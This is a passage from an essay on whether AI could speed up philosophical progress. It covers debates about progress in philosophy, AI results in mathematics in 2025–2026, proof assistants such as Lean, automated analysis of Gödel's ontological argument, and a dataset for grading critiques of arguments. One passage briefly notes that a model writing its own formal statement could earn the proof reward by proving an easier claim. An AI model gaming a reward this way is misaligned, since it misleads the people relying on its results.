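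As a substitute, Chalmers compares two lists of problems. David Hilbert posed 23 problems in 1900, and mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved another seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers haven't reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it and have come close on at most a few. Chalmers's optimistic guess is that, on the big questions of 1809, 10–20% more philosophers had true beliefs in 2009 than in 1809.

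Comparing Hilbert's problems with Russell's is a little unfair to philosophy. Hilbert chose problems he hoped mathematicians would solve in the twentieth century, while Russell chose ones that had long gone unsolved. Russell also remarked in the same book that subjects stop being called philosophy once definite knowledge about them becomes possible. Still, the gap is so wide that a fairer choice of problems would probably not close it.

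Chalmers considers seven explanations. They have different implications for AI, which the last column of the table adds.

| Possible explanation | Chalmers's reservation | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions leave philosophy once people can answer them | Psychology left philosophy without settling how mind and body are related | AI might found new sciences, but the remaining questions would still be hard |
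| There are no objective answers | This is plausible for some questions, but hardly for all | More thinking would find nothing |
| Philosophers use words differently and talk past each other | A real dispute often remains after people define their terms | AI could clear up confusions quickly |
| Philosophical claims are far from any data | So are mathematics and much theoretical science | Faster reasoning wouldn't supply the missing data |
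| Careers and loyalties keep people apart | Scientists have careers and loyalties too | AIs might be more impartial, depending on their training |
| Human minds have some flaw that gets in the way | Nobody has said exactly which flaw | A different kind of mind might do better |
| Evolution didn't select people for philosophy | It didn't select them for abstract mathematics either | Developers could train for philosophical ability directly |

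Chalmers thinks all seven explanations may be partly right, but that together they don't explain what is special about philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs should surpass people at philosophy because evolution gave people philosophical ability only as a by-product. Chalmers's reservation about evolution weakens this argument. Mathematical ability is presumably a by-product too, and people have made steady progress in mathematics, so evolution alone can't explain why philosophy has progressed less.

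In the last century or so, philosophers borrowed methods from formal logic, linguistics, neuroscience and experimental psychology. Chalmers says each brought new insights but none brought recent convergence on the big questions. A philosopher needs a further premise to get from a brain scan or a theorem to a conclusion about consciousness, and opponents usually reject that premise. The result is what he calls "sophisticated disagreement", in which critics eliminate the crude versions of a view and its defenders replace them with better ones. AI would probably speed up this process a great deal.

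### Stoljar on solved problems

Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have solved many of their problems but don't notice because new problems on the same topics replaced them. His main example is Descartes's argument that the mind isn't physical. Stoljar presents the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. Every truth is a truth about extension in space, or depends on such truths.
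2. Truths about consciousness are neither.
3. There are truths about consciousness.

Descartes could treat the claim that all truths are about extension as a statement of materialism because he identified matter with extension. Later philosophers and scientists concluded that matter is whatever fills space, and that its nature is an open question. On that view, some truths about matter are not about extension, so the claim is false and Descartes's argument against materialism fails. People still argue about consciousness and the brain, but Stoljar says they are asking a different question, just as historians of the fall of Rome don't ask exactly what their predecessors asked.

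Stoljar treats Hume's problem of induction in the same way. Hume argued that even if every emerald observed so far has been green, it is never rational to conclude that all emeralds are green. According to Stoljar, this assumes that a belief about the unobserved is rational only if past observations guarantee it. Philosophers now reject that assumption, since evidence can make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. In a 2018 post on Oxford University Press's blog, he adds W. V. Quine's 1960 question of how words can have meanings if behaviour must determine those meanings but doesn't. Researchers now agree that behaviour alone needn't determine meaning.

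Critics object that such progress is merely negative, since it consists of giving something up. Stoljar replies that anyone who faces three inconsistent claims has to give one up. He also thinks philosophers now have better positive theories, such as the idea that many conscious states consist in being aware of properties.

Stoljar's examples are less helpful for judging what thinking achieves by itself. Physicists did much to discredit the view that matter is extension, for instance by attributing mass and forces to bodies. Psychologists and linguists helped to discredit behaviourism. The problem of induction seems to be the only example in which progress came mainly from argument, but the commentators he credits with identifying Hume's assumption wrote in the twentieth century, about two hundred years after Hume.

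The case for optimism also depends on how finely one distinguishes questions. If a question ends whenever people drop one of its premises, philosophers have solved many. Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, replies that some controversies about the mind have remained essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century. Stoljar also relies on his sense of what philosophers now accept, which can be wrong. Bourget and Chalmers (2013), in *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, asked people to predict the results of the 2009 survey and found that philosophers had "quite inaccurate beliefs" about how views were distributed in their profession.

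Chalmers and Stoljar can both be right, since Chalmers accepts that philosophy makes progress and asks why it doesn't make more. Their dispute affects what an AI speed-up would look like. If Stoljar is right, doing a century of philosophy in ten years would replace many of today's questions with better ones, but it might still not settle whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

### A century of extra labour

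If a lack of labour were the main limit on philosophical progress, the profession's growth in the twentieth century should have sped it up. The American Philosophical Association began in the early 1900s with about a hundred members and had more than 8,000 by the early 1990s. Membership is only a rough measure of how many people do philosophy, but Bourget and Chalmers also identified 6,112 regular faculty members in six English-speaking countries for their 2020 survey, excluding the smallest departments.

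Even if progress grew only with the square root of labour, as in the earlier illustration of diminishing returns, an eightyfold increase in labour should mean that philosophers now make about nine times as much progress a year as in 1900. The fate of Russell's problems suggests that they haven't done so on the big questions, at least if progress is measured by agreement. They have done better on small questions. Chalmers agrees with Timothy Williamson that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964, but says they mainly learned which arguments work and which simple theories fail.

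This is a poor experiment because much of the new labour went into teaching growing numbers of students. The profession also admitted people from more varied backgrounds, which would reduce agreement even if everyone reasoned better. Journals reward authors for disagreeing with earlier ones, and parts of logic, psychology and linguistics split off into separate fields. Mathematics also grew enormously and rewards originality, yet mathematicians agreed on the answers to many of Hilbert's problems. Growth and professional incentives therefore don't prevent convergence when people can check the results.

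The way philosophers divide their work may also waste labour. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* points out that they have split the big questions into small technical ones, as scientists do, which makes sense only if they rely on each other's findings. But many philosophers doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical question by taking an expert's word for it. If a thousand philosophers each solve a small part of a problem and none accepts the others' solutions, the whole problem remains unsolved. An AI could read all their papers and combine the solutions, but it would still have to decide which ones to accept, and people would have to decide whether to accept its answer.

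### Turing, Gettier and Einstein

Some conceptual advances have won agreement quickly. Alan Turing's analysis of computation is probably the clearest example. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide whether any given formula in a basic system of logic is valid. To prove that no such procedure exists, someone first had to say what a mechanical procedure is.

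In 1936 Turing considered a person calculating on paper, who can distinguish only finitely many symbols, be in only finitely many relevant states of mind, and look at only a limited part of the paper at once. He argued that the person's work must break down into steps so simple that a machine could perform them by reading and writing symbols on a tape. He then proved that no such machine could solve Hilbert and Ackermann's decision problem.

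Turing analyzed the ordinary idea of a mechanical procedure without any experiment, and logicians accepted his analysis within a few years. Kurt Gödel, who had been dissatisfied with an earlier proposal by Alonzo Church, found Turing's convincing. Nobody can strictly prove that Turing captured the ordinary idea, because that idea is informal. But logicians proved that his definition picks out exactly the same functions as Church's, although the two look very different. Proof could therefore support the answer to a conceptual question without completely settling the question.

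In a three-page paper published in 1963, Edmund Gettier challenged the view, held by many philosophers, that knowledge is justified true belief. He imagined Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins too. His belief is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

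Argument was enough here too, if an intuition about a case counts as argument. Philosophers began proposing repairs to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief almost at once, and most soon accepted that it had failed. But they never agreed on a replacement. Of those who answered a survey question about this in 2020, 32% favoured another analysis, 31% thought knowledge has no analysis, and 24% still chose justified true belief, though some of them may have understood "justified" in a way that excludes Gettier's cases.

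In 1948 Russell described someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. The example could have refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but it had little effect in the fifteen years before Gettier published his counterexamples. An AI searching for counterexamples might have found Gettier's much sooner, but someone would also have had to recognise why they mattered.

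By 1905 physicists had good evidence for a theory in which light has a fixed speed, and good reason to think that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion. The two seemed incompatible, which led Albert Einstein to ask what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time. He proposed that people synchronise distant clocks by assuming that light takes equally long in each direction. If light also has the same speed for every observer, people in relative motion will disagree about which events are simultaneous.

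Suppose lamps at the two ends of a train flash simultaneously according to the passengers. For someone on the platform, the rear lamp flashes earlier by about

time difference = *v* × *L* / *c*²

where *v* is the train's speed, *L* its length and *c* the speed of light. For a 300-metre train moving at 30 metres per second, the difference is a tenth of a trillionth of a second, so it isn't surprising that nobody had noticed.

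Einstein's conclusion depended on earlier experiments, though he did no new ones himself. Without the evidence about light, his way of synchronising clocks would have been one definition among others. Most leading German physicists had accepted the theory by about 1911, although some early measurements of fast electrons seemed to contradict it. Later experiments confirmed it in detail. Philosophers have been less willing to accept its implications. Relativity is a serious difficulty for presentism, the view that only the present exists, because people in relative motion disagree about what is present. Yet 18% of the philosophers who answered a survey question on this in 2020 accepted presentism or leaned towards it.

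None of the advances in these cases required a new observation. Each required a new idea, and AI might supply such ideas sooner. Experts accepted each idea fairly quickly because it started from things they already believed. But these cases are famous because they succeeded, so they don't show how often a clever conceptual analysis leads to agreement. None of them settled one of philosophy's big questions, on which people have many ideas but can't agree which are right.

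### Limits of the human record

Agreement wouldn't have shown that philosophers were right. Before 1905 nearly every physicist wrongly believed that simultaneity is the same for everyone. Disagreement doesn't show that nobody is right, either, since one person can know an answer that others reject, as Chalmers grants. Other philosophers hold that people should suspend judgement when their peers disagree. On that view, an AI only as good as human philosophers might do little for anyone's knowledge even if it had the right answer, because it would be one more peer in the dispute. *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement* (Coliva 2024) discusses the problem of peer disagreement together with the lack of convergence in philosophy.

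A much better reasoner might make more progress than humans have. Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen think people aren't clever enough to answer the big philosophical questions. Van Inwagen argues that if humans were far above the necessary level, they would have made more progress, and that being only just above it would be an unlikely coincidence, so they are probably below it. Chalmers replies that this coincidence has happened elsewhere, since humans seem to be only just clever enough to answer a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions. He leaves the matter open, but suggests that if humans do fall short, they could build more intelligent machines, which could build still more intelligent ones, until one could answer the questions.

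The last century's growth is therefore a better guide to what a million AIs of ordinary philosophical ability would achieve than to what one far more able AI would. But if people lack the necessary ability, they may also be unable to follow the more able AI's arguments. For example, it could have the right answer to the problem of free will while philosophers kept denying a premise of its argument.

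## What AI results in mathematics and formal logic show

Mathematicians can settle a question with a proof, so mathematics is the best field for seeing how quickly AI can progress by reasoning alone. AI progressed extremely quickly there in 2025 and 2026.

### Two years of results

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of hard maths problems with definite answers. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between those results, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. The corrections may explain some of the rise, since a model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, but they can't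 explain most of it. An answer key for ethics might contain just as many errors, but there would be no agreed way to find them.

The problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős are a different kind of test, because many of them had no known answer. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom listed 565 of them as solved and 652 as open. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team announced that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems by itself, for a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 per attempt, each of the nine solutions would have cost about $12,000. The agent failed on 97% of the problems, but the team had chosen problems already written in formal logic, so software could reject the failed attempts. Software can't check philosophical essays this way, so a philosopher looking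 for nine correct essays among 353 would have to read them all.

Some early successes turned out to be useful literature searches rather than discoveries. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about.

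In May 2026 OpenAI announced a much more important result. An unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and mathematicians generally believed him. The model found a counterexample with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof and simplified it. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation". Other mathematicians soon improved the result, and a group of four used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

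On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from one unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

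These figures on speed and cost come from OpenAI. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat claims about solving problems with a single agent as unverified until others can use the model. Outsiders can check the proofs much sooner.

### What a proof assistant checks

Suppose someone uses Lean, a proof assistant, to check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. She defines a number as even if it equals 2 × *k* for some whole number *k*. Then she states the theorem and proves it by showing that if the two numbers are 2 × *a* and 2 × *b*, their sum is 2 × (*a* + *b*), which has the required form. Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms or theorems it has already checked. If she had written 2 × *a* × *b* for the sum, Lean would have rejected the proof.

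Lean can't check whether the definition captures what people mean by "even". If someone mistakenly defined even numbers as those equal to 3 × *k*, Lean would still accept a proof of the same form that the sum of two "even" numbers is "even". The theorem would be true, because the sum of two multiples of 3 is a multiple of 3, but it wouldn't be about even numbers.

Lean can check a proof of something that nobody has proved before, whereas an answer key requires somebody to know the answer already. Developers can therefore use Lean's checks as a training signal on open problems, without experiments or human graders, and a confident tone can't make up for a missing step. However, the reward covers only validity. It doesn't favour proofs that people can follow, and a model that also writes the formal statement could earn the reward by proving something easier than the original problem.

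Checking proofs used to be very slow. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the most efficient way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of argument and large computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that the journal's referees couldn't certify the whole proof after years of review, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. This meant translating the proof into a formal language, and such translation was slow, expert work until 2026, when AI began to do it well.

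In September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that they could do it in 30 hours by November. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way.

In mathematics, AI has sped up much of the checking as well as the thinking, which matters a lot if checking would otherwise limit the overall speed-up. Philosophers can get this benefit only for the parts of their arguments that they can formalise.

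### What has held up

The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. About 42% of the results came with a Lean proof, but the three withdrawn manuscripts didn't, as the blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*.

At the end of November, most of the remaining results were still awaiting review by independent experts. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed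 relevant to him and only one had a formal proof.

Once Lean has accepted a proof, the main remaining question is whether the formal statement matches the intended one. This is easy to check for one of the most striking October results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that determines how regularly the primes are spaced. If it is true, all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, and the manuscript proves that none has a real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for error.

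In September, OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that it said solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen compared the two proofs and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. The Lean proof is therefore not a reason to trust the written one, even if the theorem is true.

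OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. Five physicists it appointed to assess the claim accepted it on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. The physicists said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

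Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes the formal proof as a 17-million-line archive. According to Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026), the solution is roughly 250,000 pages long, and mathematicians will probably need some time before they are satisfied with it.

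### New concepts or answers to old questions

People had already posed nearly all of these problems. Some mathematicians suspect that the model generated a few of the October questions itself, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this.

Some of the proofs contain ideas that are new to experts. One October manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding a better approximation than a standard method provides is about as hard as finding an exact solution. Dana Moshkovitz worked towards a proof for much of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband Aaronson (2026) quotes her as saying that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". By contrast, the stated contribution of the 7/8 result is to make two existing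 methods compatible, and the Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Experts told Scientific American that two of the ten results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Combining existing ideas can still be very original, as the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture showed. But the new code in the Unique Games proof only had to make the proof work, which Lean can confirm, while Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure also had to fit an idea that people already had. Philosophers usually need definitions like Turing's when they try to define knowledge or free will, and there is much less evidence that AI can produce such definitions.

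Some mathematicians think choosing concepts is a large part of their work too. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls that one of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the preliminaries right. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that mathematicians also develop theories, ask new questions and connect distant areas, so an AI that solved every open problem wouldn't have finished mathematics. They are right, but this doesn't show that AI will be worse at these other activities. Developers have a clearer way to reward a proof than a good definition, so progress on definitions may well be slower.

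### Gödel's argument for God

Software has already helped to analyse a famous philosophical argument. The logician Kurt Gödel left a manuscript dated 1970 with an argument that God exists, and his colleague Dana Scott wrote a slightly different version. The argument relies on the notion of a "positive" property. Gödel explained informally that he meant positive in a moral and aesthetic sense, but in the argument itself only the axioms say anything about it. Scott's version is as follows:

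| | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both |
| Axiom 2 | If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too |
| Definition 1 | A being is God-like if it has every positive property |
| Axiom 3 | Being God-like is positive |
| Axiom 4 | Positive properties are necessarily positive |
| Definition 2 | An essence of a being is a property that it has and that necessarily implies all its properties |
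| Definition 3 | A being has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, something must exist that has that essence |
| Axiom 5 | Necessary existence is positive |

The argument then goes like this:

1. Every positive property is possible. An impossible property would necessarily imply every property, including its own negation. If it were positive, its negation would be positive too, by Axiom 2, and Axiom 1 rules that out.
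2. Being God-like is positive, so it is possible that a God-like being exists.
3. All of a God-like being's properties are positive. If it had one that wasn't, the negation would be positive, and the being would have that as well. By Axiom 4, being God-like necessarily implies all of these properties, so it is an essence of any God-like being.
4. A God-like being would also have necessary existence, because that is positive. So if a God-like being exists, one must exist.
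5. It is therefore possible that a God-like being must exist. In several standard systems of logic for "possibly" and "necessarily", anything that is possibly necessary is true. So a God-like being exists, and by step 4 one must exist.

The computer scientists Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo formalised these axioms and definitions in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (2014). They used provers, which are programs that search for proofs, to confirm that the conclusion follows. Another program found a model, a simple imaginary universe in which all the axioms are true, so Scott's axioms don't contradict each other. They also found that the argument works in a weaker logic than the one philosophers usually used for it, but fails in the weakest standard one. The programs used hand-written rules of logic and were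 not language models.

Gödel's own version is inconsistent because his definition of an essence left out the words "that it has". The prover LEO-II derived a contradiction from his axioms in 2013. Nothing could have the property of not being identical to itself, so that property necessarily implies every property. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of every being, even though no being has it. If a being had necessary existence, something would then have to exist that isn't identical to itself. That is impossible, so no being could have necessary existence. But by Axiom 5, necessary existence is a positive property, and step 1 shows that every positive property is possible.

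Philosophers had discussed Gödel's ontological argument for decades without noticing the contradiction that the program LEO-II found. Its output was so hard to read that the researchers needed a long time to understand and explain the error. *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016) presents a version that people can follow.

These results don't show whether God exists. A valid argument gives people a reason to believe its conclusion only if they have reason to believe its premises, and the provers assumed the axioms. The axioms require little. All five would hold if reality consisted of a single pebble and couldn't have been otherwise, and "positive" meant "true of the pebble". The pebble would then be God-like, because it would have every positive property. The axioms contain nothing about goodness, power or knowledge, and although the word "positive" suggests such things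 to a reader, a prover doesn't use those associations.

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had already shown that the axioms also make every truth necessary, and the provers confirmed this. If it rained in Vienna today, a God-like being has the property of existing in a world where it rained in Vienna today. Its essence necessarily implies that property, and something with that essence must exist, so it had to rain in Vienna today. The same reasoning applies to every other truth. Anyone who thinks the weather could have been different has to reject at least one axiom. The philosopher C. Anthony Anderson changed the axioms to avoid this result, and software can check his version too, but it can't show that his axioms are true.

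Other philosophers have used provers to build theories rather than to examine a single argument. In *Steps Toward a Computational Metaphysics* (2007), Branden Fitelson and Edward Zalta put part of Zalta's theory of abstract objects into the program Prover9. It proved, for instance, that every possible world is maximal, meaning that every statement is either true or false there. Paul Oppenheimer and Zalta later gave Prover9 a three-premise version of Anselm's medieval argument for God's existence. The program found a proof that needed only one of the premises, so critics now know which one to dispute.

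### Decision theory and formal epistemology

One result supports Strohmaier's optimism about these two fields. In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2011), Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss studied 20 principles for ranking sets of outcomes. An agent needs such a ranking when she knows only that her choice will lead to one of the outcomes in a set. These principles can be combined in about a million ways. Their program found 84 impossibility theorems, each showing that certain principles can't all hold together. Some of them were new and far from obvious.

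This is philosophical progress, and it took no experiments and very little human labour per theorem. But an impossibility theorem does not establish which principle to give up. A proof assistant would help even less with Newcomb's problem, because both sides already accept the calculations.

Formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, has the same mixture. Suppose Ann is 60% confident that it will rain and also 60% confident that it won't. Her numbers add up to 120%, which most people would call irrational. James Joyce and others have tried to explain why by showing that some other pair of numbers would be more accurate whatever the weather. To measure Ann's error, count what happens as 1 and what doesn't as 0, and compare those numbers with hers. Her total error is the same whether or not it rains:

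| Confidence in rain and in no rain | Sum of squared errors | Sum of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 1.0 |

With squared errors, 50–50 is more accurate than Ann's numbers whatever the weather, so the argument works. With absolute errors, 50–50 and Ann's numbers are equally accurate, and no other pair of numbers is certain to be more accurate than hers. A proof assistant could verify all of this, and an AI could quickly work out which measures of accuracy support the argument. Whether squared error is the right measure of how close a belief is to the truth is a conceptual question.

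AI could therefore speed up the formal part of both fields a great deal, but the conceptual part would still limit the overall gain.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians will probably accept more and more theorems whose proofs no human has read. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a proof can give people a priori knowledge. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, *Philosophy of Science*) begins with the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken argued that they only had to check 1,834 cases, and had a computer check them because the calculation was too long for people.

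Thomas Tymoczko concluded in 1979 that people know the four-color theorem only empirically. Their reasoning seems to need the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results, which is a fact about a piece of equipment. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed, but thought mathematics had always been empirical. Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998, comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma yesterday can use it today without first having to test her memory. Her belief in the lemma rests on yesterday's reasoning rather than on a fact about her brain. Burge thinks people may trust a computer in the same way, unless they have reason to think it is malfunctioning.

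Duede and Davey accept Burge's view for Appel and Haken's program because it did what the two men would have done, only faster. Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which case the program was checking and how. Nobody can do this for a large neural network. If a network had classified all 1,834 cases as fine after getting every test case right, people would have good inductive evidence for the theorem but no a priori knowledge of it. However, if an AI also writes a formal proof, people can run a simple proof-checker on it. The checker goes through the steps as a person would, so Duede and Davey conclude that a successful check gives people a priori knowledge, even if nobody understands how the AI found the proof or could read it.

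Tymoczko might reply that people still need empirical tests to find out whether the checker does their reasoning for them. Duede and Davey agree that the tests are necessary, but deny that the theorem rests on them. The distinction is subtle, but if trusting a tested computer made knowledge empirical, trusting pencil notes in a long proof would probably do so too, and hardly any mathematics would remain a priori. Both sides agree that people can know the theorem.

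De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which establishes that a theorem is true, from an intelligible one, which people can follow and use. A Lean archive of 17 million lines could be a logical proof without being an intelligible one. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games manuscript impossible to read without help from an AI. The AI results of 2026 would be an enormous advance if progress means having more true answers, but much of the work remains if it means understanding.

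In philosophy, a proof-checker could give people a priori knowledge that a conclusion follows from certain premises, even if the AI reached it in a strange way. People now know in this way that Gödel's original axioms are inconsistent. But a checker can't establish whether necessary existence is a positive property, or whether a rational person would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If an AI asserted without proof that a premise was true, people could judge the claim only by the AI's track record. Researchers could establish a track record for the network in Duede and Davey's example by testing it on maps whose answers they already knew, but they have no set of premises about free will that they already know to be true or false.

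## Controlled tests of AI on philosophical work

When a philosophical question has no known answer, researchers can still test whether an AI judges arguments the way careful human readers do, and they can ask philosophers to rate what it writes. Both tests use expert opinion in place of a proof-checker.

### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on the idea that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about how good an argument is. Their informal evidence is that few big philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides usually accept that certain arguments matter, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments. They add that judges agree more easily when they see an argument in context, and sometimes when they score one aspect of it at a time.

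They also assume that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions, and their only support for this is that people normally proceed this way. The history of philosophy gives some reason to doubt it, since philosophers have learned a lot about which arguments work without agreeing on the big questions.

Each item in the dataset pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects such as decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. The researchers took 168 of the positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The researchers chose some of these because their best AI judges disagreed about them, so the dataset contains more hard cases than a random sample would.

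Six people produced 1,458 ratings, and one of them, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every critique. A short item took 5 to 15 minutes. The raters gave seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
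| Clarity | How precisely a reader who makes an effort can work out what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The damage a critique does is its centrality multiplied by its strength. Suppose someone argues that Z is 75% likely because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would be enough for Z. Proving X false would lower the probability of Z by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X has a centrality of one third. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5. Its damage is then one sixth, which lowers the probability of Z from 75% to 62.5%.

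### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that nobody can derive a claim about what people ought to do from purely factual premises. One position in the dataset tries to do it:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three people gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so it doesn't make a moral claim. A historian who writes that the Aztecs believed they ought to sacrifice prisoners doesn't make one either.

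Another critique is that the second premise is partly a moral claim, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and some of them are about what people ought to do, then people ought to do those things. The same three raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, gave the failed critique 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall. Its written reasoning included the reason the critique fails, which is that the premise describes what someone believes, but the model still accepted the critique on the grounds that the premise "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical mistake, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Prompts with worked examples got models to reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these mistakes but not all.

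The example supports the idea behind the dataset, because a reader can see that the first critique fails and the second succeeds without knowing whether anyone can derive an "ought" from facts.

### Two ways to score a model

Cooper and colleagues scored models in two ways. One looks at pairs of critiques of the same position and asks whether the model puts them in the same order as the human rater. If *d* is the difference between the two human scores, then:

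- the loss is 0 if the model has the same order
- the loss is *d*/2 if the model rates the critiques equally
- the loss is *d* if the model has the opposite order

They average these losses over the pairs for each position and then over the positions. Reversing the order of two critiques that a person scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may be noise. Reversing the two critiques about Aunt Dahlia, which Cooper scored 0 and 1, gives a loss of 1.

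This method can miss serious mistakes. If Claude Opus 4 had given the good critique 0.95, its order would have been right and its loss 0, even though it had taken a worthless objection for an excellent one. The researchers therefore also compared the scores themselves:

loss = 0.5 × (difference in overall score) + 0.2 × (difference in centrality × strength) + 0.1 × (difference in correctness) + 0.1 × (difference in clarity) + 0.05 × (difference in dead weight) + 0.05 × (difference in single issue)

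If the human rater found a critique very unclear, the loss included only the differences in clarity and overall score, weighted equally. For the failed critique, Claude Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on centrality times strength, and 1 on correctness. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, about three times its average on the whole dataset.

### How closely the raters agreed

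The test depends on the quality of the human scores. To check them, the researchers had four people independently rate the same 52 critiques, and two more rate part of the set. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. The researchers asked them to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed.

By the second scoring method, the raters' first scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their scores after the discussion differed by 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5, the best model, differed by 0.17. This comparison slightly favors the people, because their own revised scores are part of the average. But three raters also did better than GPT-5 on larger sets of critiques, where Cooper's first scores were the standard. Their losses were 22% to 33% lower than GPT-5's.

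The raters settled most of their large disagreements through discussion. They came to agree closely about the strength of a critique even though they disagreed about its conclusion. This is good evidence that people can judge an argument separately from its conclusion.

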